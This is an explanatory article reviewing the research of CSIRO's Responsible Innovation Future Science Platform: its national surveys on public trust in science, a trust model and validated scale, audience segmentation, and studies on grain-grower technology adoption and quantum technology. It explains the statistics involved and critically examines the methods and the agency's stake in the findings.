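CSIRO's 2023 factsheet dates the start of the Platform to September 2017, but its current page on the closed programme, *Responsible Innovation Future Science Platform*, says "From 2019 to 2025". The dates probably refer to different things. *Responsible innovation at CSIRO* (CSIRO, 2024) dates the Future Science Platforms as a group to 2017 and the research programme on responsible innovation to 2019. In the final newsletter, in June 2025, the director, Justine Lacey, also counted six years, which fits a 2019 start.

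The factsheet lists a budget of $11.6 million up to June 2025, which is less than $2 million a year counting from 2019. CSIRO published that end date two years in advance, so the Platform probably closed because its planned funding ended, not because of a sudden cut.

The Platform's researchers studied the risks and benefits of CSIRO's own future science in three areas: genetic technologies, large environmental projects such as removing carbon from the air, and digital technologies such as AI and quantum computing. One stated aim was to help decide how technologies "will or won't be developed", so in principle the public's views could count against a project as well as help promote it.

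### The 2021 baseline survey

The survey programme began with a national survey of more than 4,000 Australians in 2021. Rod McCrea and four colleagues, not including Bentley, wrote the report. They asked what people thought of researchers, the institutions that employ them (including CSIRO itself), the rules that govern new technology and its likely effects on society.

CSIRO's *Is the Australian public on board with responsible innovation?* reports that Australians' views were, on average, modestly favourable. Respondents gave scientists most credit for thinking ahead about the effects of their work. They were less impressed by how broadly scientists engage with the public, and less confident in the regulation of new technology. They also trusted the scientists in research organisations more than they trusted the organisations.

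McCrea's team ran a follow-up survey in 2022. Both surveys took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists and vaccines were often in the news, so the averages may not reflect opinion at other times. The relationships between people's answers, which the next paper was about, are less likely to have changed.

### A model of public trust

"Responsible innovation for disruptive science and technology" was published in 2024, with McCrea as first author and Bentley as fourth of five. According to CSIRO's *Advancing responsible innovation* (2024), it presented the first statistical model to link public perceptions of responsible innovation, trust and expectations of what science will do for society. The paper also used a survey of more than 4,000 Australians, almost certainly the one from 2021.

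The model has four possible sources of trust. If a laboratory wants to release a gene-edited fish to control a river pest, for example, people may consider whether its scientists have listened to those who live along the river and changed their plans as a result. They may also consider whether the scientists follow research ethics rules, whether the laboratory has a plan in case the fish spreads, and whether the law would stop a careless laboratory from going ahead.

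McCrea and colleagues found that all four were linked to trust. Trust and confidence in how institutions manage risk were in turn linked to the expectation that future science will be safe, sustainable and fair. The baseline report had linked this expectation to perceived benefits as well as to trust and confidence. This makes sense, since people who see no use for the fish have little reason to expect good to come of it.

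According to CSIRO, the model explains almost 80% of public trust and 70% of expectations. This does not mean that 80% of Australians trust science. It refers to differences between people, and statisticians calculate it as:

R² = 1 − (average squared error using the model ÷ average squared error when guessing the mean for everyone)

In an invented example, people rate their trust from 1 to 7. If a researcher guesses the mean for everyone, her average squared error is 2. Predicting each person's trust from that person's other answers reduces it to 0.4, so R² is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8, which is very good for a survey of attitudes. Her typical error falls from about 1.4 points to about 0.6.

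CSIRO takes the high figures as a reason for confidence in the findings, but they could also reflect an overlap in meaning between the two sets of questions. Saying that research institutions manage risk well is already close to saying that you trust them. If the questions overlap, answers to one set will predict answers to the other very well without explaining much about where trust comes from. Most people have also never seen a laboratory's contingency plans, and they may infer that the plans are good from a general feeling that scientists are decent people.

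CSIRO nevertheless concludes that trust is "strengthened when we can clearly demonstrate" the four elements. The survey didn't test this, because participants only reported what they already believed and nobody demonstrated anything to them. A fairly cheap experiment could test it by randomly giving people one of two descriptions of the gene-edited fish project. The descriptions would be identical except that in one, the scientists consulted local residents and changed the design. If people who read that version trusted the laboratory more, the consultation and design change would be the reason.

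### Building a scale

The trust model suggested that how scientists behave towards society matters to the public, and Bentley led the work on measuring how the public sees that behaviour. "Public perceptions of responsible innovation", published in 2025 with Bentley as first of five authors, presents a scale, which is a set of statements that people rate, with the ratings combined into a score for something that can't be observed directly.

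Bentley's team started from four dimensions of responsible innovation that earlier scholars had proposed: anticipation, inclusivity, reflexivity and responsiveness. Anticipation means thinking ahead about what a technology might do, and inclusivity means involving people from outside the laboratory. Reflexivity means that scientists question their own aims and assumptions, and responsiveness means that they change course because of what they have learned. An invented example of an item for responsiveness is "Scientists change their plans when the public raises serious concerns", rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

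Researchers usually write far more items than they need, then drop those that people misunderstand or that don't fit with the rest. *Consumer‐Perceived Responsible Innovation*, which presents another team's scale built on the same four dimensions, started with 53 items taken from academic papers, older scales, interviews and AI-generated suggestions. To validate the remaining items, researchers have to show that the scale gives consistent results and measures what they intended.

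Consistency is called reliability. If several items measure the same belief, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, which most researchers would accept. But twelve items with an average correlation of 0.25 also give 3 ÷ 3.75 = 0.8. A long scale can therefore look reliable even when its items are weakly correlated.

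Researchers also check whether the answers group as the theory predicts. Scholars can distinguish reflexivity from responsiveness, but members of the public may only think about whether scientists listen. Their answers to the items on both would then rise and fall together, and it would be hard to justify two separate scores.

Validity is harder to establish, but one method is to check whether scores on the scale correlate with answers to related questions. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* did this for a twelve-item measure of trust in scientists. Scores correlated at 0.71 with confidence that scientists act in the public's interest and at −0.34 with the belief that outside interests bias them, both in the expected direction. If the first correlation had been close to 1, the two measures would have been nearly identical and the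 new one would have added little.

Bentley and her co-authors used two waves of national surveys to develop their scale of public perceptions of responsible innovation, which CSIRO says is the first validated scale of its kind. Some items will correlate by chance in any one set of answers, and a second wave shows which ones. The waves were probably the 2021 and 2022 surveys. If so, Bentley led the analysis of data that her colleagues had mostly collected before she arrived.

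Even a fully validated scale of this kind measures what the public thinks scientists do, which may differ from what they actually do. A careless laboratory with good publicity might score higher than a careful but little-known one. CSIRO writes that the tool lets researchers assess how innovation "aligns with societal values in real-world contexts", but it can do so only to the extent that the public is well informed.

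### Champions, supporters, moderates and sceptics

An average can hide a lot of disagreement. Scientists would get an average rating of 4.5 out of 7 if 100 people all rated them 4.5, but also if 75 rated them 5.5 and 25 rated them 1.5. An agency that knew only the average could not tell whether everyone mildly approved or a quarter of the population was hostile.

"Australian public opinions of responsible innovation", published in the 2026 volume of *Technology in Society*, divides the public into champions, supporters, moderates and sceptics. The same five people wrote the paper and the scale. Studies of this type generally use a statistical procedure to group people with similar answers, and the researchers choose how many groups to keep and what to call them.

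Both choices affect how the results look. The four names run from most to least favourable, so the groups may be parts of a single scale. If so, a supporter near the boundary may have more in common with the nearest moderate than with most other supporters. An agency learns more from groups that differ in kind. For example, some people might think scientists anticipate risks well but ignore the public, while others think the reverse. Both could have the same total score, but they would want different things from CSIRO.

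A separate CSIRO study, *Public attitudes to genetic technology for invasive pest control* (2024), sorted 1,149 Australians into certain objectors, fence sitters, cautious supporters and certain supporters, and examined how they might want to be informed and involved. Grouping people this way is most useful when researchers have a decision to make about each group. For example, they might offer more facts to fence sitters, who may want them, but not to certain objectors, who may already have plenty.

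### Grain growers and quantum technology

Two papers from 2026 cover particular technologies rather than science in general. Bentley wrote "Knowledge is power" with Jessica Irons and Roger Lawes for the journal *Precision Agriculture*. It is about the Australian grain industry, and its subtitle is "the importance of subjective knowledgeability for supporting technology adoption". Subjective knowledgeability is how much people feel they know. Like digital confidence in Bentley's AI surveys, it may not match reality.

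Suppose two growers know equally little about software that adjusts fertiliser across a paddock, but one feels well informed and buys it. If the feeling led to the purchase, a field day where growers try the software might increase adoption more than a technical manual would. It might also lead some of them to buy expensive equipment that doesn't suit their farms, because people can feel knowledgeable and still be wrong. Growers who have used a system for three seasons will also feel that they know about it, so adoption can itself produce the feeling.

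McCrea led the other paper, "Shaping quantum futures", with Bentley as fourth of five authors. It examines which Australians engage with quantum innovation, when and why. Quantum technologies use the behaviour of matter at very small scales for computing, sensing and secure communication. Only 27% of Australians had heard of them in May 2024, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *At a glance*. Most respondents to any national survey on the subject will therefore be new to it, and some will make up an opinion on the spot to be helpful.

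CSIRO's *Australians want a say in emerging technologies* (2026) describes a project, separate from McCrea's paper, that brought 39 members of the public together with 18 quantum specialists. Beforehand, 74% of the citizens said they knew little about the subject. They discussed imagined futures in regional healthcare, data protection and supply chains, and were less concerned about whether the technology would work than about who would control it and share in the benefits if it did. Afterwards, about 90% said they understood it better.

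Discussions like this show researchers how people weigh one concern against another, which CSIRO's *Exploring Public Dialogue on Quantum Technologies* describes as difficult to learn from surveys. But 39 people who agreed to spend time talking about quantum physics can't represent all Australians. A larger survey, ideally one that gave people some information first, would be needed to support the news release's conclusion that "Australians" were asking about the conditions for developing quantum technology, not whether it should exist.

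### From stated expectations to trust and behaviour

In the 2024 model, trust comes before expectations, so people who trust research institutions expect better outcomes from them. The order could also be reversed, since someone who expects a cure for her illness may trust the people working on it for that reason. Researchers could investigate this by surveying the same people repeatedly and checking which answer tends to change first.

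The link to behaviour is weaker still, because the trust model predicts some survey answers from others. People who say they trust research institutions may still refuse a particular vaccine or food. The grain study comes closer to measuring behaviour because it is about adopting technology. The consumer scale's developers also set out to examine whether what it measures influences people to adopt or avoid products. A comparable test of the Platform's model would measure people's trust and later record whether they accepted a specific technology when offered it.

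In Brown's article for CSIRO, Melanie McGrath, Bentley's co-author on AI research, says people's trust in an AI system should match what the system can do, because too much trust is unsafe and too little is wasteful. The same standard seems right for laboratories, since a research agency that raised public trust without improving its conduct would make the public worse at judging it.

### A science agency asking about science

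CSIRO has a stake in the answers, since its staff were asking the public about organisations like their own. Its 2024 report on responsible innovation lists "increased public confidence in science and technology" among the things it hopes to establish. In the video that accompanies Brown's article, McCrea says that research organisations and those who govern them benefit from knowing what matters to the public and "being in step with that". In the final newsletter, CSIRO's Lacey wrote that trust must be "earned, maintained, and continually renewed" through open and inclusive practice. She had not expected the work to make the agency examine "who we are".

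The published results give some support to this defence, since they include findings that an agency seeking only praise would be unlikely to publish. People trusted scientists more than the organisations employing them, and thought scientists were weak at including the public.

The choice of questions is harder to defend on these grounds, because a survey can only identify sources of trust that its questions cover. In CSIRO's *Building trust in science and technology*, Lacey listed funding transparency among the issues that an earlier survey had shown needed exploring. The four elements of the 2024 model do not include who pays for research, although many people would want to know this before trusting a laboratory. People who distrust official science may also be less willing to fill in a survey about it, in which case samples underrepresent sceptics.

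An outside team could use Bentley's scale to check the results. Bentley has returned to the University of Queensland, but she is not entirely an outsider, because universities were among the institutions the public rated in 2021 and CSIRO's factsheet lists her university as a Platform partner.
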